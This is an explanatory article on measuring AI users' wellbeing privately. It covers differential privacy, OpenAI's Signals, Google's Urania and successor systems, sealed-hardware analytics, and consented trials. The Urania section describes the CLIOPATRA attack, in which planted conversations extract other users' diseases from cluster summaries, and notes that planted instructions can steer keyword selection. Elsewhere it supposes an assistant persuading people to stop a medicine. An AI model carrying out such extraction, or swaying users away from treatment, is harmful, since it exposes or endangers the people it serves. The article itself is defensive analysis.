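An exact total can expose someone even without names. Suppose a developer runs a distress classifier on a million users and publishes that it flagged 1,500 of them. Marta then deletes her account, and the developer repeats the count and publishes 1,499. If Pavel knows that Marta left and that nobody else's result changed, he can infer that the classifier flagged her. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both totals are far above any sensible minimum.

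Differential privacy is the usual formal defence against this kind of subtraction. The developer adds random noise to each total before publishing it, and a mathematical rule sets the amount of noise.

### The definition in words

Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, such as every user's result with and without Marta's. A mechanism M is a procedure that turns a dataset into a partly random result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

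Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The privacy budget is ε (epsilon). The factor e^ε is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

This also limits how much a reader's beliefs can change. Suppose Pavel knows everyone else's result and thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the classifier flagged Marta. If the developer publishes a count with ε = 1 and δ = 0, those odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 9, or a 23% chance. The limit holds whatever else he knows and however good his software is.

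The allowance δ covers rare failures. A procedure that published each person's full record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million people and a δ of one in a million, it would expose one person on average. The usual noise methods don't fail in this way, but the definition permits it, so δ should be no larger than one divided by the number of people, and preferably much smaller.

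### Noise for a single count

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result. The classifier either flags a user or doesn't, so one user can change the count by at most 1. The simplest method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width is

b = sensitivity / ε

and its standard deviation is √2 × b. If Marta's record moves the true count from 1,499 to 1,500, the whole curve of possible published figures shifts by one. Its height at any point then changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

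With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The developer might publish 1,499 or 1,502, and 95% of the time the figure would be within 3 of the true count. This error is tiny compared with the classifier's mistakes, which could easily shift the count by hundreds. The noise doesn't grow with the number of users, so a published count of 1.2 million people would also be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

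Nothing anyone does to the published figure can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the raw data. This property is called post-processing. The developer can round the figure, turn it into a percentage or give it to a language model to describe, and Pavel can analyse it for as long as he likes.

The developer can also publish how much noise it added so that readers can work out a margin of error, and doing so doesn't weaken the protection. Rounding and deleting small numbers give readers less information for estimating the error. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) studied how people who use such data deal with the noise. They wrote documentation on the noise in two sets of Wikipedia page-view counts, one protected by rounding and the other by differential privacy.

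### What repeated releases cost

A developer that wants to track a trend has to publish counts repeatedly, and each release reveals a little more about the users. If the classifier flagged the same user every week for a year, an observer could average the 52 weekly counts, and much of the noise would cancel out. Under basic composition, the budgets of separate releases add up, so 52 releases at ε = 1 have a combined budget of 52, which provides no meaningful protection.

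To keep the year's total privacy budget at 1, the developer can give each week a budget of 1/52. The width b then rises from 1 to 52, and the noise in each weekly count has a standard deviation of about 74.

Asking more questions about the same users requires more noise. EmoClassifiersV1, OpenAI's set of prompts for detecting emotional cues, has 25 classifiers, and one user could trigger all of them in the same week. This raises the sensitivity of the week's results from 1 to 25. The width of the noise becomes 25 × 52 = 1,300, and its standard deviation is about 1,840, which is more than the 1,500 people the developer was trying to count.

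Better accounting recovers much of the lost accuracy. Basic composition treats the year's 1,300 counts as if every one of them could leak as much as possible in the same direction. Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, allows a tighter calculation that uses the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One user can change each of the 1,300 counts by 1, so the sensitivity on this measure is √1,300, or about 36. The textbook formula for the noise is

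σ = (sensitivity / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

With ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, σ is about 190. Solving the exact condition for Gaussian noise instead reduces σ to about 150. In return, the developer has to accept a δ above zero, and with a million users δ should be no larger than one in a million.

### Randomising answers on the user's device

All these calculations assume the central model, in which the developer holds everyone's true result and adds noise only when it publishes. Users have to trust the developer with the true results. In the local model, each user's device randomises the result before sending it.

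For a yes-or-no result, the device sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73% of the time. A "yes" from Marta's phone is then weak evidence that she was flagged, because an unflagged user's phone also sends "yes" 27% of the time.

The developer can still estimate how many users are flagged. If 1,500 of a million users are flagged, it would expect about 269,600 "yes" answers, of which only about 1,100 come from flagged users. It subtracts the roughly 268,900 expected if nobody were flagged, then divides by 0.46, the difference between 73% and 27%. The estimate averages 1,500, but its standard deviation is about 960, so a single estimate could easily be zero or 3,000.

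The local model is much noisier because every user's device adds its own noise, whereas the central model adds noise once. The error grows with the square root of the number of users, but the count grows in proportion to that number, so the relative error shrinks with scale. With 100 million users and the same rate of distress, the developer would be estimating a count of 150,000 distressed users with a standard deviation of 9,600.

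Local differential privacy protects labels taken from conversations less than it seems to. Most assistants run on the developer's servers, so the developer already has the text, and scrambling the label on Marta's phone does not hide what she wrote. The method makes more sense for data the developer doesn't already have, such as her answer to a question about loneliness.

### What survives in wellbeing data

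The table compares these options, each with a total budget of 1 for everything a user contributes.

| What the developer releases | Standard deviation of the noise | Error to expect 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One count, central | 1.4 | up to 3 |
| 52 weekly counts, central | 74 | up to 156 |
| 25 counts a week for a year, Laplace noise | 1,840 | up to 3,900 |
| 25 counts a week for a year, Gaussian noise (textbook formula) | 190 | up to 370 |
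| One count, local | 960 | up to 1,900 |

Totals stay largely accurate in the central model. A developer that wants to know roughly how many of its users show signs of distress loses almost no accuracy by adding noise, provided it doesn't run too many other queries on the same data.

Changes from one week to the next are much harder to detect. Both counts contain noise, so with 52 weekly counts the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 104. The number of flagged users would have to rise by about 210, or 14%, to be distinguishable from the noise. If a model update increased distress by 10%, or 150 people, the developer would probably miss it in the first week but could detect it by comparing the average of the four weeks before the update with the average of the four weeks after. Using many weeks also reduces the effect of noise on slow trends, so a straight line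 fitted through all 52 counts could reveal a rise of about 70 people over the year.

Noise obscures small groups the most. Splitting a million users by region needs no extra noise if each person belongs to only one region, because one person can still change only one of the counts. But with 100 equal regions, each would have about 15 flagged users, too few to detect with weekly noise of 74. The groups that a wellbeing team worries about most, such as recently bereaved people who use the assistant all night, may be even smaller.

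These losses depend heavily on the number of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even noise of 1,840 is only about 0.15% of that count. A company of that size could therefore publish weekly totals for dozens of classifiers under a strict privacy budget, but a start-up with 50,000 users could not.

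Differential privacy cannot accurately show a single person's trajectory, because it is designed to hide each person's data. In their study of voice users, Phang and colleagues fitted a line to each heavy user's emotional cues over time. Marta's line would depend entirely on her data, so if a developer published it, the noise needed to protect her would hide the trend. But the developer could calculate every user's line internally and publish a noisy count of how many were rising. Each user would change that count by at most 1, so a single release would again need noise of only 1.4.

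### Protecting a conversation or a whole person

The definition of differential privacy refers to one record, and developers can choose what counts as a record. A record is a single conversation or message under record-level privacy, and everything one person has written under user-level privacy.

Suppose Marta has 200 conversations with the assistant, the classifier flags all of them, and the developer publishes the number of flagged conversations with ε = 1 for each conversation. The added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is enough to hide whether any particular conversation was in the data. But removing all of Marta's conversations lowers the published total by about 200, and anyone who knows the rest of the data can see the drop. The guarantee for her whole history has an ε of 200, which is too weak to offer any meaningful protection.

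There are three ways to protect her whole history:

- The developer can add enough noise to hide 200 conversations, which means a standard deviation of about 280. It also has to ignore anything beyond a user's 200th conversation, since someone else may have 5,000.
- It can use at most five conversations from each user, which reduces the noise to about 7. But this discards most of what the heaviest users wrote.
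- It can count people instead of conversations, for example everyone with at least 20 flagged conversations in a month. Each person then changes the total by at most 1.

The third option suits research on dependence, which shows up across many conversations but hardly at all in any single one. Record-level privacy would hide what Marta wrote on one night in May, but not the fact that she wrote every night. The choice also affects systems that summarise text. *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio, treats each conversation as a record, so its guarantee weakens for someone with many conversations.

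### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects the classifier's counts but does not correct its errors. If half of the 1,500 flags were mistakes, the noisy total would still be off by about 750 people, and its small margin of error could make it look more trustworthy than it is.

Adding noise to published figures also does not restrict who reads the raw conversations. *OpenAI Reportedly Pays Contractors $50+ an Hour to Review ChatGPT Chats* (Abdullahi, September 2026) describes leaked materials suggesting that contractors review some ChatGPT conversations.

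The guarantee also permits true conclusions about groups. Suppose a private release shows that nurses on night shifts are five times as likely as other users to be lonely. Marta's employer might then guess correctly that she is lonely. This is not a breach under differential privacy, because the employer would have drawn the same conclusion if she had never used the assistant.

This is a problem for small groups. If the data include 12 nurses from Marta's ward and the classifier flags all 12, a single count at ε = 1 will probably come out between 10 and 14. A reader would conclude that most or all of them were in distress. A minimum group size is therefore still useful alongside the noise. *Urania* compares its minimum with a group's noisy size, because a cut-off based on the exact size could reveal when one conversation had brought the group up to the minimum.

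### OpenAI Signals

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Signals, a public dataset of statistics on ChatGPT conversations that uses differential privacy. According to the launch report (OpenAI, 2026), software classifies the messages, and OpenAI adds noise to the figures and publishes them only for sufficiently large groups. The dataset excludes users who declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training.

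The report does not mention epsilon, but the technical notes that OpenAI supplies with the first version do. They set ε to 2 and δ to 1/N, where N is the number of messages that users in the sample sent in the period. The guarantee covers single messages. One message can appear in at most 21 of the tables and can change one cell in each by at most 1.5, because OpenAI weights some days slightly more than others. The sensitivity is therefore

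√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI then finds the smallest Gaussian σ that satisfies

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Δ is the sensitivity and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The notes don't give N or the resulting σ. But for any N between a million and a trillion, the formula gives a σ of roughly 15 to 23 messages, in a monthly sample of 100,000.

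OpenAI reduces the noise further because it uses only a random sample. An outsider can't be sure that a given message was in the sample at all, which is itself a form of protection. If s is the share of messages sampled, OpenAI can calculate the noise with a larger budget,

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) / s)

and with δ′ = δ / s, and still meet the original guarantee for the full set of messages.

Sampling probably causes more error than the privacy noise. If 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, as in the analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,900 of them, and that number would vary by about 43 from sample to sample by chance.

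OpenAI's calculation counts only a message's effect on its own label, but removing a message could also change the labels of up to ten later ones. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the classifier can see up to ten earlier messages in the conversation when it labels a message. This should rarely matter, because a random sample of a month's traffic will seldom include two messages from the same conversation.

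The same page says the noise protects "any single individual (or small group)", which is more than the technical notes guarantee. For a user who sent 200 messages in a month, a budget of 2 per message could add up to 400. Sampling makes this user's actual risk much lower. If all users together sent 10 billion messages that month (an invented figure), the chance that the sample included any of this user's messages would be only about 0.2%. But users would lose that protection if a developer analysed every conversation, as it might to study rare crises.

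Another of OpenAI's safeguards makes user-level privacy harder to provide. OpenAI separates messages from accounts before classifying them, which protects users from its researchers. But a developer has to know which messages came from the same person to limit how much one person contributes or to count people instead of messages. A random code for each account would be enough, though researchers would then see a person's labels together.

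OpenAI strengthened the privacy protection for the newest figures in version 3.0, released in October 2026. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports an epsilon of 1 for the third quarter of 2026 and weaker protection for earlier months. The monthly sample grew to a million messages, and OpenAI withholds any figure that represents 100 or fewer weighted messages. Rijo does not report whether the new epsilon still applies to single messages. The older months have also been included in more than one release. A message from 2024 was covered at ε = 2 in the first version and at more than 1 in the third, so its total epsilon is above 3 under basic composition.

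### No wellbeing measure in Signals

Signals contains no measure of distress, loneliness or dependence. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 spreadsheets in version 3.0, which divide messages by topic, purpose, country, age group, subscription plan and other categories. The closest category to emotional support is "self-expression". It includes messages that OpenAI's classifier labels as relationships and personal reflection, such as "Im feeling worried", but the published data combine these with small talk and role-play. A rise in the category could therefore mean more loneliness or more role-play. Requests for tips on reducing stress fall under "practical guidance", along with questions about skincare and flat tyres.

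Other figures are easy to misread as signs of dependence. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses Signals data to show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. That could include both people who have come to rely on it for comfort and people who have found that it can plan meals.

Differential privacy does not explain the omission. In the October release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) breaks down work requests into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, far more detail than a few monthly rates of distress would need. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a sample of a million messages would include about 500 such messages, well above the minimum of 100. The figure for possible psychosis or mania, 0.01%, would come to about 100 and might be withheld.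 An age group or country would need more than a fifth of the sample for its suicide figure to pass the minimum, so breaking the results down by group would soon become impossible.

Even then, the figures would leave out some of the people who matter most. In the first version, OpenAI removed deleted conversations and the messages of people whose accounts it had deactivated or banned. Someone who wrote about suicide and then deleted the conversation would not be counted. The figures would also leave out teenagers who gave their real age, but could include those who claimed to be 19.

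## Private summaries of text and analysis inside sealed hardware

OpenAI can add noise to Signals because every figure in it is a count of messages in a predefined category. There is no obvious way to add noise to Clio's grouped summaries, because they are made up of sentences.

### Why free text resists differential privacy

Marta can change a count of flagged users by at most 1, so a little random noise hides her contribution. But if a model reads 150 conversations and describes them, hers could change any word of the description, or the model could quote her. Enough noise to hide every such change would make the description unreadable.

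A single rare word can also reveal that someone's conversation was used. If "Inverness" appears in a description only when Marta's conversation is in the data, anyone who sees the word learns that her conversation was included. Tamkin and colleagues said that formal guarantees were hard to apply partly because Clio's descriptions were rich.

*Urania*, a paper by researchers at Google, describes a system that reduces conversations to counts, adds noise to the counts, and has a model write descriptions from the noisy counts alone.

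### How Urania describes a cluster

Like Clio, Urania starts by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into coordinates. It then places the cluster centres with a private version of k-means, which adds noise to hide how much one unusual conversation can pull a centre towards itself. This step releases the centres but not which conversations belong to which cluster.

Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest cluster centre. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Marta's conversation about the flat might get "divorce", "property", "housing", "legal letter" and "sleep", but it can't get "Pavel" because his name isn't on the list.

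Urania counts how often the model chose each keyword in the cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes the description from those keywords without seeing any conversation or summary. Someone who plants instructions in a conversation can therefore influence the keywords chosen for that conversation, but can't make the last model copy private details from another conversation in the cluster.

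The keyword list could leak information too, since a word might be on it only because one person used it. The researchers tried building the list from WildChat, which is public, so the list would reveal nothing about the private conversations. They also built lists from the private conversations, keeping only words whose noisy counts passed a threshold. In one version, the threshold left several thousand words, which a model cut to about 200.

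### Why the budgets add up

Marta's conversation affects the output in several places. It pulls on a cluster centre, adds 1 to a cluster's size and adds up to 5 to the keyword counts. An observer could combine these clues. Each step can multiply the probability of a given result by at most e^ε for that step, so the limit for all three together is

e^ε(centres) × e^ε(sizes) × e^ε(keywords) = e^(ε(centres) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords))

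A keyword list built from the same conversations adds a fourth privacy budget. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so changing Marta's conversation changes only that cluster's keyword counts. Counting keywords in 3,000 clusters therefore uses no more privacy budget than counting them in one.

The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared it with their own simplified version of Clio and measured how many of that version's topics Urania recovered.

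| Setting | Budgets (centres + keywords + sizes + list) | Total ε | Largest change in probability | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 | 17 | 24 million times | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 8 | 3,000 times | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 148 times | 0.078 |
| No noise | – | – | No limit | 0.907 |

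Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular conversation is in the data could, in the worst case, become 94% sure that it is. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time.

### What the summaries lose

As privacy tightened from the loosest setting to the strictest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step alone, from a total ε of 17 to 14, removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. *Urania* attributes much of the loss to the private clustering, which places some centres so far from the data that no conversations are assigned to them. The researchers suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. A wellbeing team would need to know, because the missing topics could include most of the painful ones.

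A language model acting as judge chose the surviving private summaries over the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because a few common keywords make for a shorter and more focused description. But both kinds were poor, averaging below 1.4 when the judge scored them separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

Another measure compared each private summary with the most similar non-private one. The average similarity stayed around 0.75 and was highest at the strictest setting. This measure cannot detect lost topics because it checks only the summaries that remain.

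### A rare cluster about self-harm

Suppose 500 of a million conversations are about self-harm. If each cluster holds about 150 conversations, as in the researchers' simplified Clio, those 500 could fill three or four clusters of their own. With only 300 clusters, the average cluster would hold about 3,300 conversations. The 500 would probably end up in a larger cluster, perhaps one about health and feelings, and make up about 15% of it.

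If Urania then sampled 100 conversations from that cluster, about 15 would get the keyword "self-harm". Each conversation can contribute five keywords, so with a keyword budget of 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 7. Across 200 keywords, the largest upward error would typically be about 25. A word the model never assigned could easily outrank "self-harm", and the description might mention only stress and sleep. The same noise could put "self-harm" into the description of a small cluster about gardening.

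A larger sample would help. If Urania sampled 1,000 conversations, about 150 would get the keyword, which is far above the noise. The keyword would still reach the description only if it were on the list and among the cluster's most common keywords. Staff could add it to the list by hand without weakening privacy, since their choice would not depend on anyone's conversation.

Differential privacy does not by itself make this loss unavoidable. A developer could run a self-harm classifier on the same million conversations and publish an almost exact count of its flags with ε = 1. It could also screen the conversations with the classifier and run Urania only on those it flags, so that the clusters distinguish kinds of self-harm conversations. The screening uses no extra privacy budget if the classifier judges each conversation separately. But both methods require someone to know what to look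 for. Neither Urania nor Clio would show a group of six people whom an assistant had persuaded to stop taking a medicine.

### Urania under attack

*CLIOPATRA*, which shares an author with Urania, tested its planted-conversation attack on a simplified version of Urania. That version left out the noisy sizes and the minimum size, and its keyword list included every disease. It also used an ε of 25 or 50, far looser than any value in Urania's own tests.

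At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases that the attacker extracted were correct, depending on the models running the system (48% with Claude). When the same attack was used on Clio, every disease it extracted was correct. Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a cluster's description, so the attacker could not trust the descriptions. At ε = 50, the share of correct answers rose to between 58% and 100%.

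The noise therefore made the attack less reliable even where the mathematical guarantee was almost meaningless. But 48% is still a serious leak, since a random guess from the 47 diseases on the list would be right about 2% of the time. These results don't show how well the attack would work against the full system at a budget of 5 or less.

### Successors and real use in 2026

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They published about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, less than a hundredth of the value in Urania's strictest test.

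Random sampling probably accounts for much of the difference. If the study had sampled one conversation in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), an ε of about 3.7 within the sample would meet the published limit. The guarantee again covers single conversations, so the limit for someone with 200 conversations could reach 8.

The study was about uses such as product pictures and school diagrams, not wellbeing, but a wellbeing team using the same method would face the same limits. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the labels against the conversations, so they treat the results as directional. They also had no information about individual users, so they couldn't tell whether anyone came back, which researchers studying dependence would need to know.

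Two newer methods avoid some of Urania's losses. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) replace Urania's private clustering, which they blame for sudden drops in quality. Their system counts keywords across all the conversations, adds noise to the counts, and has a model propose topics from the words whose counts pass a threshold. A model then sorts each conversation into a topic, and the system repeats the process within each topic.

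With a very small privacy budget, few or no keywords survive, and the model proposes topics mostly from general knowledge. These topics are still sensible but reveal little about these particular users. In tests with ε between 0.1 and 10, Calliope's descriptions matched their conversations better than Urania's did. But the test data were short requests, tweets, film reviews and news articles, which are much simpler than a long conversation about a divorce. Calliope also cost more to run, at about $175 on the largest dataset compared with $40 for Urania.

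*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) releases a table instead of descriptions. Analysts submit their questions in advance, and a model selects the table's attributes, which for wellbeing research might be "living situation" and "mentions loneliness". The system then classifies every conversation by these attributes and produces an artificial table that preserves the main relationships between them but contains no real person's row. An analyst could use it to ask whether people who had recently moved mentioned loneliness more often, which a set of cluster descriptions can't answer well.

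On WildChat with ε = 1, an AI agent answered 63% of factual questions correctly using only the SHIP table, and 6% using Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because it was given the questions beforehand, while Urania is meant for exploration. Rare categories can still fall below SHIP's privacy threshold and drop out of the table. A model suggests categories that are likely to be missing, so "self-harm" could be restored, but a harm that nobody had imagined probably would not be.

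### Keeping the text from the company itself

Urania's guarantee does not stop the developer's own staff from reading the raw conversations. Three other approaches try to.

On-device analysis keeps the text on the user's phone. A small model there might read Marta's conversation, label it "lonely" and send only the label. But phones can run only limited models, and the analysis uses their computing power. Like noise added on the phone, this method also adds little privacy if the developer's servers already hold the chats.

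Secure aggregation also hides the labels. Suppose Marta's phone holds a 1 and another user's phone holds a 0. The phones agree on a random number, say 37. Marta's sends 1 + 37 = 38 and the other sends 0 − 37 = −37. Neither message reveals a label, but they add up to 1, the correct total. Real systems do this among many phones, or split each answer between servers run by organisations that promise not to cooperate. An operator could still fill the group with fake phones, subtract their known answers and recover Marta's, so some systems also have each phone add a little noise. Secure aggregation works well for sums, but it doesn't give a language model the text it has to process.

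Trusted execution environments can run a language model on private text. They are sealed parts of a processor that encrypt their memory, so the machine's operator cannot simply read it. In principle, cryptographic methods can also run a model on encrypted text, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes this as requiring a lot of computation in practice.

A user also needs to know which program the sealed hardware is running, since that program could still send every conversation to others. Remote attestation lets the user check. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. If anyone changes the program, the fingerprint changes. Before sending anything, the user's phone can compare this fingerprint with that of a published program.

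### Google's system, step by step

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that combines sealed hardware with differential privacy. In the paper's example, Google wanted to know what people discussed in the transcripts that its Recorder app stores on their phones.

1. The phone prepares a message containing only the data needed for the task.
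2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the access policy, which states which programs may process the data.
3. It encrypts the message, attaches the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to sealed programs that the policy allows.
5. A Gemma model inside the seal reads one upload at a time and assigns a topic. The system wipes the model's working memory after each upload.
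6. Another sealed program counts the topics and adds noise, and analysts receive only the noisy totals.

The public log stops Google from showing one policy to outside inspectors and a different one to Marta's phone. Anyone can trace the logged software to its open-source code. The key service also records how often each upload has contributed to a result, so an operator can't keep repeating a query to average away the noise. Restarting the service to erase this record would also erase the decryption keys.

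Other companies use parts of the same approach. Apple has collected statistics by adding noise to data on people's devices, and has used a related method to learn which scenes are common in its Photos app. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp run language models on sensitive data in protected servers, but they answer users' requests rather than produce research statistics. Meta's Papaya system also uses sealed hardware, and it produces statistics across many devices.

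### Threats that remain outside the seal

If Google's system works as designed, neither Google's staff nor an intruder who takes over the ordinary servers that carry the uploads can read them. Differential privacy then protects users from people who read the results. Together, these protections guard against more threats than Urania does alone. Cheu and colleagues also plan to run private clustering inside the sealed hardware.

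Side channels remain a problem because an operator can still observe the length of encrypted data, how long a program runs and which parts of memory it uses. If an assistant used a similar system, a long upload from a user's phone every night would reveal something about that person's evenings, even if no one decrypted it. Cheu and colleagues describe protection against such leaks as unfinished work.

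Users must also trust the chip's maker. Google's design assumes that the maker is independent of the company running the analysis and does not collude with it. Apple both designs the chips and runs the service in Private Cloud Compute, so its users can't rely on that separation.

The sealed hardware also does not prevent an operator from choosing a bad query. The access policy fixes the privacy budget and the method for adding noise, but not the prompt given to the model. As the system is described, an operator could replace "What is this transcript about?" with "Does the speaker sound depressed?" under the same policy. The noise would still limit what anyone learned about a single upload, but people who had accepted a count of topics might object to a count of how many speakers sound depressed. The privacy guarantee covers each upload separately, though Cheu and colleagues plan to let developers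 extend it to, for example, everything a person uploads in a week.

A poorly worded prompt is also harder to detect when nobody can read the text. Reviewers could measure its error rate only on conversations that users had agreed to share, not on ordinary uploads. The model in Google's deployments had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so results from a larger model might not carry over to it. Google was adding graphics processors to the system to run models with more than 20 billion parameters.

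Cheu and colleagues do not describe using the system to study distress, loneliness or dependence on an assistant. The closest example they mention is Google Health Studies, which provided aggregate information about people's health.

Sealed hardware could still solve the problem of matching emotional labels to survey answers, for which OpenAI used an internal identifier in its voice study. Marta's phone could ask her the eight questions on the short UCLA loneliness scale and upload her answers with her chats from that week. A sealed program could label the chats, match the labels to her score and add both to a noisy table. The developer would learn how often people who scored as lonely had written anything that showed it, without any employee seeing Marta's answers or chats.

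## Trials and cohorts with consenting users

A sealed program could match Marta's questionnaire to her chats without anyone reading either. The result would be a correlation between what she writes and how she feels, which would not show whether the assistant had changed anything. To find that out, researchers need people who agree to take part in a study.

Consent lets researchers collect what a log leaves out. They can give people a loneliness questionnaire at the start and again a month later, and analyse each person's answers and conversations together. They can also let chance decide who uses which assistant. Nobody can observe how lonely Marta would have been in May without the assistant, but if a coin toss divides 1,000 people like her into users and non-users, night shifts and divorces will be about equally common on both sides, so

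average effect ≈ mean loneliness of those assigned the assistant − mean loneliness of those assigned to go without

Chance still leaves some imbalance. With n people in each group, the estimate has a standard error of about

SD × √(2/n) × √(1 − r²)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the correlation between people's scores before and after. With 500 people per group and no starting questionnaire, that is 0.063 standard deviations. If r is 0.85, the starting questionnaire cuts it to 0.033, as much as the researchers would gain by more than tripling the number of participants.

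### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues recruited American adults through CloudResearch, an online panel, and paid them $100 for completing the four-week trial. An independent ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants explicitly agreed to have their individual data and conversations analyzed. OpenAI removed any identifying details it found before passing the text and audio to MIT. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

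Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three modes (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three conversation tasks, which made nine groups. For the tasks, participants either chose their own topics, received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, or received a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

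The table shows the main differences after four weeks, apparently in points on each questionnaire's scale. A dash marks a comparison with no reported difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialisation (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | +0.03 (uncertain) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
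| Personal against open-ended topics | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Each extra standard deviation of daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are small. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so the neutral voice's advantage over text is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest effect of voice, on dependence, is about 0.15. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who used it longer, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

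Because participants had consented, the researchers could run classifiers on their chats. The classifiers rated 47% of ChatGPT's typed replies as empathetic, compared with 43% of replies in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. A difference in outcomes between the text and voice groups could therefore come from the content of the replies, not only from hearing a voice.

Across all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, compared people using the app with a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, so only the difference between them can be attributed to the app.

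### Why the link with heavy use is not causal

In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not randomly assign usage time. They set a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants chose how much longer to use it.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which accounts for much of their existing loneliness but not for anything that happened during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night. The study took its starting scores for dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so adjusting for them also removes some of any dependence that formed during that week.

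Adjusting for daily use weakens the comparisons between voice and text. The engaging voice led people to chat longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The study's main models held time constant, so they compared people who chatted equally long in each group. But someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group and keener than most of the text group. Matching on time therefore undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. A safer estimate would compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they chatted.

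A trial of heavy use would have to randomly assign how much people use an assistant. Zhao and colleagues came close when they paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Assigning people to use an assistant for an hour every night would be harder to justify because it would expose them to the suspected harm.

### Whether people follow advice

Grouped summaries can show that an assistant gave questionable advice, but rarely whether anyone took it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, to each have one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with the model, which was given one of eight sets of instructions,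 while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobbies group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% did. Giving GPT-4o access to personal information about the participant raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

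These figures overstate how much GPT-4o changed what people did. Participants reported their own behaviour, and someone GPT-4o told to see a doctor about her knee may have already booked the appointment. Researchers could measure influence more directly by randomly giving people with the same problem different sensible advice, then checking whether their actions differed.

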